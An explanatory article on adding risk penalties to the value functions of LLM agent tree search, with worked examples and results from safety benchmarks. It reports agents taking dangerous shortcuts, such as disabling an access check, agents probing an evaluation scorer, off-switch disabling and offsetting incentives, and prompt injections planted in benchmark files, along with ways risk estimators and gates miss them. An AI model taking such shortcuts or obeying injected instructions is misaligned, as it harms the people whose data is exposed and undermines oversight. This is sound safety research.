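# Risk penalties in the value functions that guide LLM agent search, and whether they stop dangerous shortcuts

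## How agents search over plans and where the risk penalty enters

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, clicking a link or calling a tool, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. The simplest agents commit to each action as soon as the model proposes it. Others search by generating several possible continuations, scoring each for how likely it is to complete the task, and further exploring those that score well. Search is much older than language models (chess and Go programs rely on it), and since 2023 researchers have used it to raise agents' success rates on web, programming and question-answering tasks.

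A search that optimises a score will find high-scoring plans, including ones nobody would have approved. A *dangerous shortcut* is a trajectory that scores well on the task by causing or risking harm that the agent's designers did not want. One remedy is to subtract a risk penalty from the score, so that the search selects a harmful plan only if it does much better on the task than safer plans.

Agents do take such shortcuts. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, an AI-evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer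 worked, rather than to steal answer keys. The incident did not test a search penalty, so it does not show whether one would have helped.

### Plans as trees, and the value function

In a hypothetical example, a company's nightly data job has begun to fail, and the company tells an agent to get it to pass. The agent could find and repair the fault, an honest repair that succeeds with probability 0.80. Or it could switch off an access check that the job keeps failing, which succeeds with probability 0.95 but opens the data to people who have no right to it. Each option has a *risk cost*, a number that represents the harm an action or trajectory may cause. The honest repair has a risk cost of 0, and switching off the check has a true risk cost of 0.10.

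The *state* is the condition of the environment at some moment, including the job's code, its configuration and who holds which permissions. An *action* changes the state or reveals something about it, and the agent gets back an *observation*, such as an error log. A *trajectory* is the agent's actual or planned sequence of states, actions and observations. Agents rarely see the whole state. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) note in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* that an agent browsing a website may not be able to see the site's database, so their method scores a position from the instruction and the observations alone. Risk estimates are limited in the same way, because an agent that cannot see who has access to a table cannot tell what switching off the check would expose.

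Possible trajectories from one starting point form a tree. The root is the present state, each branch is an action, and the node it leads to is the resulting state. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called LATS, in which each node stores the task text and every action and observation so far. Because a node includes this history, two routes to the same configuration occupy separate nodes.

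A graph of plans can merge such routes or drop the histories altogether. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) drops them. Its nodes are tools, and an edge records that one tool can supply information another needs. A plan is a path from what the agent already knows to a tool that would satisfy the request. Values computed from the graph alone did worse than a plain relevance ranking over the same graph, because a graph of tool types does not distinguish a correct call from a call to the same tool with a wrong argument. In the data job, the repair and the shortcut might both be edits to one configuration file, so the graph could represent them identically.

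At any moment the search has expanded some nodes and merely reached others. The ones it has reached but not expanded make up the *frontier*. To choose among them it needs a *value function*, an estimate of how good a state or partial trajectory is. For LLM agents this is often just a language model with a prompt. Koh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the instruction, the screenshots and the actions so far, and asked whether the agent had succeeded, had failed, or had not succeeded yet but was on the way. Those answers counted as 1, 0 and 0.5, and the value was the average over 20 sampled answers. Zhou and colleagues combine a score that the model gives the trajectory, after the environment has responded, with a bonus for actions that the model proposes repeatedly when sampled several times. (Their paper uses the letter λ for the weight between those two numbers, which has nothing to do with a risk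 penalty.)

Both teams measured how much their agent's performance depended on this estimate. On 200 web tasks, Koh and colleagues' agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 30.0% with a weaker open model as the value function, 37.0% with GPT-4o, and 43.5% when the search could read the benchmark's true reward. In LATS, removing the language model's score cut accuracy on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, from 0.63 to 0.37, close to the 0.32 scored by an agent without search. The loss was large even though the environment told the agent whether each final answer was right. These models are old and the absolute figures are dated, but the dependence on the value function also matters for safety, because a search that exploits an accurate score well will also exploit a score that leaves out harm.

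### One cycle of search

Best-first search is the simpler of the two common methods. In Koh and colleagues' version, the frontier is a queue of states ordered by score. The search takes the top state off the queue, computes its value, and records the state if it beats the best one so far. If the value reaches a preset threshold or the search uses up its budget (20 states in the main experiments), the search stops and the agent goes to the best state found. Otherwise, the language model proposes up to five next actions. The system executes each one on the website, adds the resulting states to the queue, and backtracks to the entry with the highest score. New states enter the queue under their parent's score because scoring them on arrival would have required more site resets. With GPT-4o as the agent, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks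 on rebuilt versions of popular websites.

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) keeps running statistics on every node instead of a queue. Zhou and colleagues' cycle begins with selection, in which the search moves down from the root, choosing at each level the child with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus for few visits. When the search reaches the bottom, it expands the tree: the language model samples several actions, typically five, and the environment returns an observation for each. The value function then evaluates the new nodes, and the search follows the highest-scoring ones until the task ends in success or failure.

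The last step is the *backup*, which uses scores found deeper in the tree to update the values of earlier nodes. The search averages the final result into the value of each node on the path, so a node that averaged 0.60 over four visits moves to 0.68 if the fifth returns 1. After a failure, LATS also has the model write a short reflection on what went wrong and adds it to the prompts for later attempts.

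The two methods differ mainly in backup. MCTS uses the score of a state ten steps down to update the estimated value of the first action that led there, whereas in Koh and colleagues' search each state keeps the score it first received.

Both methods assume that the agent can return to an earlier state. LATS does this by pasting in the earlier text, where the task allows that, and Koh and colleagues reset the website and replay the actions. This assumption still limits where people use search. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* includes no search-based baseline in its experiments, partly because branching a tool environment requires a resettable state and partly because the pilot runs exceeded their budget.

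Much agent search in 2026 still works this way. *SYMPHONY* (2026), which plans with a mixed team of language models, and *Agent Alpha* (2026), which operates desktop computers, both use MCTS. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that autonomous agents typically use 20 to 50 simulated runs. They judge tree search most effective when the final result can be checked reliably, as code can with unit tests.

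Some newer agents search inside a *world model*, which predicts what an action would do, so the search can try a plan without executing it. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes text-based world models that stand in for the environment during tree search. *GATS* (2026) builds its world model in advance, so planning itself needs no calls to a language model. *TreeFlex* (2026) departs further from the older pattern by saving the agent's intermediate states as a tree and leaving the choice of branch to the language model. This design seems to have no explicit selection score from which to subtract a risk penalty, so the penalty would have to go into the model's training reward or its prompt.

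### The penalised selection rule

In ordinary MCTS there is such a score, and the penalty is one more term in it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, worked out the rule for planners that must keep an expected cost under a limit. They tested it on planning problems that ranged from a toy example to very large ones, and on an Atari game, years before LLM agents. At each node the search takes the action with the highest value of

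Q(s, a) − λ·C(s, a) + c·√( ln N(s) / n(s, a) )

The symbols mean the following.

- s is the state at the node where the search now stands, and a is one of the actions available there.
- Q(s, a) is the average task value of the simulated runs that took action a from state s.
- C(s, a) is the average risk cost of those same runs from that point on. For an LLM agent it is nearly always an estimate, and the *risk estimator* is the rule, model or LLM prompt that produces it.
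- λ is the *penalty weight*: how much task value one unit of risk cost cancels.
- N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, n(s, a) is the number of times it took a from there, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has seldom tried.

The first two terms, Q − λC, form the *penalised value*. When λ is 0, the rule is the ordinary one that LATS and *SYMPHONY* use. Lee and colleagues keep separate running averages of Q and C and combine them only when choosing, so they can adjust λ while the search runs. A designer can also fix λ beforehand.

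In the data job, if λ is 2 and the risk estimator is right, the repair has a penalised value of 0.80 and the shortcut has 0.95 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.75. Suppose the search has visited the starting state 20 times, taking the repair 15 times and the shortcut 5 times, with c at 0.5. The exploration term adds about 0.22 to the repair and 0.39 to the shortcut, giving totals of 1.02 and 1.14, so the search visits the shortcut next. The penalty makes the search visit the shortcut less often but does not rule it out. Lee and colleagues drop the exploration term when the search is over and the agent must act, so the agent chooses the repair because 0.80 is higher than 0.75.

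The rule does not change expansion, so the language model proposes shortcuts as often as before. A *hard filter*, which removes candidates judged unsafe before the rest are ranked, acts during expansion. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023), for instance, uses a learned safety critic to cut off branches whose predicted total cost exceeds the limit as the tree expands, and leaves the other steps of MCTS unchanged.

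The rule also does not change the stopping condition. LATS ends the search at the first trajectory that completes the task. Suppose a designer added the penalty to its selection rule and changed nothing else. If the third simulated run switched off the access check, the job would pass and the search would end, perhaps without ever having tried the repair. The penalty could not affect the result after that, however large λ was.

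Best-first search has no exploration term, so the penalised value replaces the raw one in the queue order, the record of the best state and the threshold test. If the threshold test still used the raw value, with a threshold of 0.90, the shortcut's 0.95 could end the search before the agent had considered the repair. Koh and colleagues wrote that the value function "offers a natural way to encode safety constraints at inference time", and they also suggested a classifier that would stop the search from expanding states reached by destructive actions. They presented both ideas as directions for deployment and further research, not as results.

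### Accepted and missed unsafe choices

A search that applies the risk penalty everywhere it should can still choose the shortcut. An *accepted unsafe choice* is an unsafe action that the estimator predicted to be risky but whose task score outweighed the penalty. A *missed unsafe choice* is an unsafe action that the estimator scored as safe. The data job can produce either one, depending on the penalty weight and the estimator's output for the access check.

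| Penalty weight λ | Estimated risk cost of the shortcut | Penalised value of the shortcut | Penalised value of the repair | Final choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.80 | shortcut (accepted) |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.80 | repair |
| 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | shortcut (missed) |
| 100 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | shortcut (missed) |

In the first row, the estimator detected the risk, but the weight was too small to change the outcome. The second row shows that a larger weight fixes this. In the last two rows, the estimated risk is zero, so raising the weight fifty-fold has no effect. Those cases need a better estimator or a safeguard that does not depend on the estimate. "Accepted" describes only the result of the arithmetic, not a deliberate judgment that a passing job was worth compromising the access check.

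Estimates in between are harder to classify. Suppose the estimator returns 0.02 for the access check instead of the correct 0.10. At λ = 2, the shortcut then has a penalised value of 0.91 and is chosen, although the correct estimate would have ruled it out. Whether the estimator missed the risk depends on the threshold for "scored as safe", so anyone counting the two kinds of failure has to set that threshold first. A larger λ could still prevent the shortcut here, but it would also penalise every other action with a nonzero estimate more heavily, including harmless ones.

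If unsafe actions become rarer after researchers add a penalty, they cannot tell from the drop alone which kind of failure remains. To find out, they need the estimated risk of each action at the moment the agent chose it, and a judgment, made without the estimator, of whether the action was unsafe.

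## What counts as risk and how it is scored

The data-job example assumed that switching off the access check has a true risk penalty of 0.10. In a working search, a risk estimator has to produce that number from whatever information it receives, and the estimator covers only the harms its designers found a way to include.

### Ratings attached to tools

The simplest risk estimator is a table of tool ratings. Before the agent runs, a designer rates each tool, perhaps 0 for one that only reads logs and 4 for one that changes permissions, and the search looks up the rating of every tool a plan calls. (A method called Risk-Aware Causal Gating works from tool ratings.) The lookup takes almost no compute, gives the same answer every time, and is easy for an auditor to check. But it uses only the tool's name, so it can't account for the arguments of the call, the state of the system or what the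 call will do.

In this invented example, each rating point adds 0.025 to the risk, and λ is 2. The agent has a permissions tool rated 4, a general-purpose command shell rated 1 and a code editor rated 0. Switching off the access check with the permissions tool has a penalised value of 0.75, as before, so the search prefers the legitimate repair, made in the editor, at 0.80. But a shell command can switch off the same check and expose the same data with a quarter of the penalty. Its penalised value is 0.95 − 2 × 0.025 = 0.90, so the search picks it. If the repair also needs the shell, both plans incur the same penalty, and no value of λ can change which one the search picks.

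The objective assigns penalties by tool name, but harm depends on what the tool is used to do, so two routes to the same harm can have very different scores even though the arithmetic is correct. Using the permissions tool to *tighten* access also incurs the full penalty, as though it were a leak. Rating the shell 4 would remove the difference in scores between the two routes, but every harmless shell command would then carry the same penalty as a change of permissions.

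### A danger counter in a formal planning problem

Rating individual calls instead of whole tools would help, but the same call with the same arguments can be harmless in one state and dangerous in another. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, give the example of a household robot that has to put down a knife and can safely place it on the table unless a child is near the table. Their benchmark, DESPITE, includes this kind of dependence on state in the planning problem.

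In a formal planning problem, a state is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. DESPITE adds a danger counter, d. Some actions are designated danger actions, and each of these has a condition and an increment. If a plan executes danger action a in a state where its condition holds, then

d (after) = d (before) + δ(a)

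where δ(a) is the increment. In every other case d stays the same. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and d ends at or below a limit. In DESPITE the counter starts at 0 and the limit is 0, so a single triggered danger makes a plan unsafe.

Such a counter could supply the risk cost in a penalised search. It would take the full formal state and the action as input, and its output would be exact and repeatable. For the data job, a designer could specify that switching off the access check adds 1 to d whenever the table holds restricted data.

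The weak point is coverage, because actions outside the designated set never change d. A harm that nobody listed therefore adds no penalty. If the designer marked the permissions tool as dangerous but forgot the shell, the shell route would have a risk penalty of 0. The search would then make an unsafe choice that the penalty missed, whatever the value of λ, even though the counter had worked as written.

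The counter assumes that each action has one definite outcome, so it cannot represent a 1% chance of a leak. It also lets actions that reduce danger, such as cleaning up a spill, subtract from the count, and it compares only the final count with the limit. A plan that causes a spill (+1) and mops it up (−1) therefore ends at 0, the same as a plan that never spilled anything, even if someone slipped before the spill was cleaned up.

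Listing dangers takes work even with a language model's help. Zhang and colleagues used one to turn household planning benchmarks, a database of social norms and US hospital injury records into 33,728 candidate tasks, of which 12,279 passed automatic checks and human review. The human reviewers' rejections were concentrated in the tasks drawn from social norms, which required the most subjective judgment.

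Their experiments used the counter to grade plans, not as a penalty. The team hid it from 23 language models and asked each one for plans. The models could read the relevant facts, such as the child being near the table, but nothing told them which actions were dangerous. On 1,044 difficult tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan only 0.4% of the time, yet 28.3% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best safety record, but nearly one in five of its working plans still triggered a danger. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, just over half did. These models are from 2025, so the rates are probably out of date.

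Many of the dangerous plans were literal shortcuts. A typical DESPITE task takes about five actions, and the safe plan needs one more than the unsafe one. The models were less likely to plan safely when the safe plan needed more extra actions.

Models that planned better were not much more cautious. Across 18 open-source models, the share of tasks with a working plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but the share of plans that avoided danger (whether or not the plan would have worked) stayed between 38% and 57%. For three proprietary reasoning models, that second share was higher, at 71% to 81%. Social dangers such as privacy violations were especially hard to avoid, making up 18.4% of the tasks that were easiest to do safely and 40.0% of the hardest. The leak in the data job is a danger of this kind, and it would not show up in a sensor reading or error message.

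### A language model prompted for a safety score

A designer who cannot list every danger can ask a language model how safe a state looks. The model can draw on its training to identify harms the designer never thought of. The DESPITE results are a reason to be cautious about its judgment, but the models in that study were asked only to plan. Asking about hazards directly might produce better judgments.

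Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, tested such a score as a baseline for their own training method. The agent was Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that takes images and text, controlling a simulated household robot on a benchmark called IS-Bench. Its hazards include a stove left burning and food placed on a dirty plate. The method looked one step ahead:

1. The model proposed two possible actions.
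2. The system saved the simulator's state and executed the first action.
3. The same model received the resulting image, the task, the action just taken and the history, and returned a safety score from 0 to 1.
4. The system restored the saved state and scored the second action in the same way.
5. The robot took whichever action had the higher score.

The scoring prompt listed eight kinds of hazard, including fire, electric shock and food contamination. It instructed the model to return 0.5 when uncertain and a score below 0.3 for clearly unsafe outcomes.

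Lookahead made the agent worse. Without it, the agent completed 21 of 32 test tasks (65.6%), one of them safely (3.1%). With lookahead, it completed seven (21.9%), none safely. On 147 variants with an extra object in the scene, completion fell from 89.9% to 24.4%, while safe completion rose only slightly, from 5.1% to 6.1%. Each decision took 24 to 30 seconds and each task 10 to 12 minutes. The main test set is small and the team did not report variation across repeated runs, but the drop in completed tasks is too large and consistent to attribute to chance.

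The method chose actions by safety score alone, with no task value and no λ, so the experiment does not test a penalised value. The method could choose an action that achieved nothing as long as it looked harmless, and a robot that kept choosing such actions would run out of time because each episode allowed at most 30 steps. This would explain the lost completions, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

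It would not explain why safety did not clearly improve. The short horizon may be part of the explanation. Of the 321 safety conditions in IS-Bench, 244 apply only at the end of the episode, when, for instance, the tap must be off. An image taken just after the robot turns on a tap doesn't show whether the robot will turn it off later. Also, if both proposed actions are unsafe, even perfect scoring cannot produce a safe choice.

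The same model chose actions and scored their results, so if it overlooked a dirty plate when choosing, it might overlook it again when scoring. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of this "common-mode failure", in which shared data and representations cause two parts of a system to fail together. Lee, Jeong and colleagues did not try lookahead with an independent scorer, so their results do not show how much using the same model for both tasks mattered.

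After training on pairs of safe and unsafe actions taken from the same situation, the same model completed 28.1% of the test tasks safely, with no scoring at run time. Without that training, it completed 7.1% safely when it reviewed each proposed action and tried again if it judged the action unsafe.

Anyone using a prompted score in a penalised value would also have to choose its scale. The obvious conversion sets risk to 1 minus the safety score. An uncertain score of 0.5 then gives a risk of 0.5, and at λ = 2 the search subtracts 1.0, which is more than the task value of either plan in the data job. The prompt set 0.5 as the score for uncertainty regardless of how much harm the state would cause.

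### A trained predictor of immediate and accumulated risk

Some trajectories become dangerous gradually. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each operation looks routine, but together they publish confidential data. DreamGuard is a small trained model that tries to detect this pattern before the agent takes the next action.

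DreamGuard receives the task instruction, the observations and actions so far, and the proposed action. A language model with fixed weights converts this text into lists of numbers. A recurrent network, which updates a running summary at each step, then predicts what that summary will be after the proposed action. DreamGuard uses the prediction to compute an immediate-hazard score, for an action that would cause harm at once, and a prefix-risk score, for a trajectory that is drifting towards harm. It averages recent prefix-risk scores so that weak evidence can accumulate, then combines the average with the immediate-hazard score.

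The training labels determine how far ahead the prefix-risk predictor can be expected to warn. The target is 1 at the first hazardous step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before the hazard, and about 0.26 three steps before. Earlier steps have a target of 0, so the first step of a ten-step leak has the same label as an ordinary file operation.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its alarm thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then tested it on separate SafetyDrift trajectories and on three other benchmarks without adjustment.

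| Benchmark | Unsafe trajectories missed | Safe trajectories flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafetyDrift | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 25.8% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 22.8% | 9.8% |

It missed roughly a quarter of the unsafe trajectories on the unfamiliar benchmarks. That rate may understate the problem for a search, because an alarm at any point counts as a detection in the test, even after the harmful action. A search needs the right score on the node it is about to choose. It also compares many candidates at once, so a given error rate can matter more than it would for a single proposed action.

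Both scores contributed. On ASSE-Security, removing the immediate-hazard predictor cut detection from 77.2% to 37.5%. Removing the prefix-risk predictor raised detection slightly, to 83.4%, but also raised false alarms from 9.8% to 24.9%.

The team also ran DreamGuard live as a gate that could stop a GPT-5.1 agent before each tool call. Across 48 unsafe cases, the safety rate rose from 18.8% without a guardrail to 72.9% with DreamGuard, while the success rate on 52 harmless cases fell only from 94.2% to 90.4%. Each DreamGuard check took about 25 milliseconds, compared with about five seconds for each safety score in SafeBranch's lookahead. DreamGuard would therefore be far more practical in a search that has to score hundreds of nodes.

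DreamGuard's labels record whether a step is hazardous, but not how severe the hazard is, so leaking one test record and leaking a customer database could both score 0.9. A gate can reasonably stop both, but a penalised value has to weigh each harm against the task, which requires an estimate of severity as well as likelihood.

When a search plans inside a world model, the estimator can only score what the world model predicts. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For example, a world model trained to predict whether the data job will pass could leave out who has access to the table, since access doesn't affect the result. An estimator that relies on its predictions could not then detect the leak. DreamGuard is trained to make its predicted summaries useful for recognising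 hazards, which helps, but only with hazards that somebody labelled.

### Impact measures

Danger lists, scoring prompts and training labels all require somebody to define harm. Impact measures were meant to avoid this. They penalise an agent for changing what it can do afterwards, on the theory that almost any serious damage closes off options. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine. The machine could have made many kinds of product, so breaking it interferes with many possible goals, probably including the one the designers meant to specify.

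Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as it could. (This is a different quantity from the task value Q in the search rule.) The penalty compares acting with doing nothing, written ∅:

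penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The method divides this sum by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. It then multiplies the result by λ and subtracts the product from the task reward.

Suppose the data-job agent has three auxiliary goals: running other jobs, reading the customer table and keeping complete logs. If it does nothing, their attainable values are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, which add up to 2.0. Switching off the access check raises the value for reading the customer table to 0.8 and leaves the other two unchanged. The penalty is therefore 0.6, or 0.30 after dividing by the 2.0 total. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the action's reward falls by 0.20, even though nobody labeled the action as dangerous.

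In that example the penalty falls on a *gain* in the agent's abilities. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure that counts only losses. For every possible state, relative reachability measures how much harder the agent's action has made that state to reach, then averages these losses. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to a reference state, gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. Relative reachability penalises breaking a hundred more heavily. But it would give little or no penalty for switching off the access check, because the agent can switch it back on. Turner and colleagues penalise gains for a related reason. An agent that disables its own off-switch keeps more options than one that people shut down,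 and a measure of losses alone would not penalise this.

Neither measure forbids change outright. Krakovna and colleagues contrast an agent that could walk around a vase with one asked to make an omelette. A penalty of the right size exceeds the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette, so the second agent may break eggs. The same trade-off allows an agent to accept unsafe choices whenever the task reward is large enough.

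#### The choice of baseline

An impact measure needs a baseline, a state to measure change against. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent can be penalised for changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna et al. built a simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the measure counted it as damage, and the penalised agent took the dish off the belt. In the data job, the same baseline could favour a plan that stopped colleagues from updating their own records.

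A second candidate is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. This *inaction baseline* removes the reason to interfere with the sushi, but it introduces *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its good work to lower the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with an agent that earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt. If the data-job agent was rewarded as soon as the job passed, the highest-scoring plan could be to repair the job and then break it.

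The *stepwise inaction* baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is safe, the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it alone. But this baseline still misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on a moving belt, the vase is not broken at that step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline.

Turner and colleagues quantify this with an example in which the agent can disable an off-switch during either of the first two steps. Their single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waits one step could still disable it at the second. If the comparison were with shutting down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on future reward, or 250 at their setting of γ =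 0.996. Both papers fix the baseline by comparing what would follow if the agent acted now and then did nothing with what would follow if it did nothing from the start. This requires a model that can predict those futures.

The experiments took place in small grid worlds. Turner and colleagues drew auxiliary goals at random, and in one world five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it could not be retrieved. A version that learned by trial and error, without the forward projection, failed the off-switch test, as the calculation predicts. With λ above 1, the agent never finished a task that ended when it reached the goal, because ending the episode reduced every auxiliary value to zero. This made the scaled penalty 1 and the reward for success 1 − λ, which is negative. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure,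 each with a stepwise baseline and forward projection, avoided interference, offsetting and insensitivity to the size of the damage. They did not claim to have found every bad incentive.

#### Harm that leaves the agent's options unchanged

Impact measures remove the need to list harms, but they measure the agent's options, so they can miss harm to other people. Suppose the data-job agent can already read the customer table and emails a copy to an outsider. It can still run the same jobs, read the same table and keep the same logs, so its attainable values may hardly change, even though the customers have permanently lost their privacy. Adding "keep the table private" to the auxiliary goals would capture this loss, but that again requires someone to think of the harm in advance.

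Language-model agents also lack the tables of attainable values that can be computed in a grid world. *Relative reachability* would require averaging over every state of a company's systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts attainable utility preservation by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions, which could come from a language model. It adjusts λ during use with conformal methods, which are statistical procedures that set a limit from observed errors, and derives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. People must still decide which outcomes count as undesirable, and a leaked table adds nothing to the penalty if none of the scoring functions responds to it.

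## How the penalty weight decides between the shortcut and the safe route

Assume for now that the risk estimator is always right. In the data job, the shortcut and the repair have the same penalised value when

0.95 − 0.10λ = 0.80, which gives λ = 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5

The search chooses the shortcut when the penalty weight is below 1.5 and the repair when it is above 1.5. For any two plans, the threshold is the riskier plan's advantage in task value divided by its extra risk.

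The threshold rises as the safe route gets harder. If the fault is hard to find and the repair's chance of success drops from 0.80 to 0.60, the threshold rises to 0.35 / 0.10 = 3.5. A search with λ = 2 would have chosen the repair before, but now it switches off the access check, even though the leak would be just as harmful. A fixed λ therefore gives less protection on tasks where the safe route is less likely to work.

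λ also depends on the units. If the designer scored task value from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the original threshold would be 150. A λ that works with one value function can be far too small or too large for another.

### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use a penalty of this kind in a search over an agent's tools. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, decides which tools an LLM agent can see at each step. Every tool has a contract that lists the facts it needs and the facts it produces. A plan is a chain of tools leading from what the agent already knows to the goal, and the search looks for the chain with the lowest cost:

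cost(plan) = Σ cᵢ + λ · Σ riskᵢ

Here cᵢ is the cost of using tool i, which is 1 in the experiments, so the first sum is the number of steps. The risk rating is 0 for tools that only search or read, 1 for reversible changes such as moving a file, and 4 for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as deleting a file or sending money. Every complete chain reaches the goal, so this λ sets the trade-off between safety and plan length, whereas in the data job it sets the trade-off between safety and the chance of success.

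Compare a chain of L_safe low-risk steps with a shorter chain of L_risk steps, one of them high-risk and the rest low-risk. The safe chain costs L_safe. The risky chain costs L_risk + λ · risk(HIGH). They are equal at

λ† = (L_safe − L_risk) / risk(HIGH)

Chains in the benchmark have at most six steps, so a safe chain can be at most five steps longer than a risky one. With risk(HIGH) at 4, the threshold for that worst case is 5/4 = 1.25. At exactly 1.25 the two paths tie, because a single high-risk step totals 1 + 1.25 × 4 = 6 and so do six safe steps. The safe path is therefore guaranteed only when λ is above 1.25, not at 1.25 or more as Iyer and Babu write. Their default is 2.

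The high-risk rating of 4 was chosen so that the search would never prefer one irreversible action to a short chain of reversible ones, but the cost function ensures this only for very short chains. At λ = 2, one high-risk step costs 9 and each medium-risk step costs 3. Three medium-risk steps therefore tie with one high-risk step, and four cost 12, so the search would choose one irreversible action over four reversible ones. A larger λ would not change that, because four medium-risk steps have the same total risk as one high-risk step and take longer.

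After the search has ranked the chains, the system separately checks the next tool in the best one. It shows the agent a medium- or high-risk tool only if the state already contains authorisation for it, such as a confirmed recipient for an email. If the authorisation is missing, the system shows the agent a tool that could obtain it. If no trusted tool can, the system withholds the risky tool and asks a person to intervene.

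#### The RiskGate results

Iyer and Babu tested the method on RiskGate, a benchmark they built from 100 simulated email, calendar and file tools. It has 182 tasks, of which 102 are ordinary. The other 80 make a risky tool look useful before the agent has authorisation for it. The agent will eventually need the tool in some of these tasks, such as replying to an email, but never in others, such as summarising one. Twenty of the 80 offer a risky shortcut past the authorised route.

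The benchmark also plants malicious instructions in the emails and files the agent reads. The agent in the main experiment was a simple program that obeyed every such instruction that named a tool it could see.

| Method for choosing visible tools | Tasks completed | Unauthorised tools shown per task | Malicious instructions that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show every tool | 100% | 76.16 | 100% |
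| Match keywords in the request | 100% | 5.51 | 100% |
| Show tools whose inputs are available | 100% | 3.11 | 75% |
| Shortest chain, ignoring risk | 100% | 0.11 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0 | 0% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, λ = 2 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The team tested the penalty weight λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. At every setting, the method showed no unauthorised tools and let no malicious instruction succeed. The penalty has no effect when λ is 0, so the authorisation check was responsible for the safety result.

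Raising λ increased the share of tasks completed from 89% at 0.5 and below to 100% at 1 and above. With a small λ, the search kept choosing the shortcut, the check blocked it, and the task failed. The 11% of tasks that failed matches the share that had a shortcut (20 of 182). With a larger λ, the search chose the longer, authorised route and completed the task.

Seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon showed the same pattern on the 80 harder tasks. Each model called the targeted tool in 25% of the attacks when the system ignored risk, and in none with the full method at λ = 2. But when Iyer and Babu let the malicious text forge the authorisation, attacks on the simple program again succeeded 25% of the time, even at λ = 2. They wrote the tasks, risk ratings and attacks themselves, and had not yet tested the method on an independent benchmark.

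### When every route is risky

A penalty can only change the ranking of the available plans. Suppose the data job has no harmless repair. Switching off the access check still has a task value of 0.95 and a risk cost of 0.10, and the only alternative is to give administrator rights to the job, with a task value of 0.70 and a risk cost of 0.08. Once λ exceeds 12.5 (the 0.25 difference in task value divided by the 0.02 difference in risk cost), the search chooses the administrator rights. Even at λ = 1,000, it goes ahead with them, because their penalised value of −79.30 is higher than the −99.05 for switching off the check. If the two plans had the same risk cost, λ would not affect the choice.

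The search can refuse only if the designer makes stopping one of its options and gives it a value. If stopping and reporting the fault has a value of 0 and no risk, the search stops once λ exceeds 9.5, where both plans fall below zero. If the designer considers a clear report useful and gives stopping a value of 0.20, the search stops once λ exceeds 7.5. If the designer treats an unfinished job as a serious failure and gives stopping a value of −1, the search continues until λ exceeds 21.25. The value of stopping matters as much as λ here. Risk-Aware Causal Gating can refuse at any value of λ because it has an authorisation check.

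### Setting λ from a risk budget

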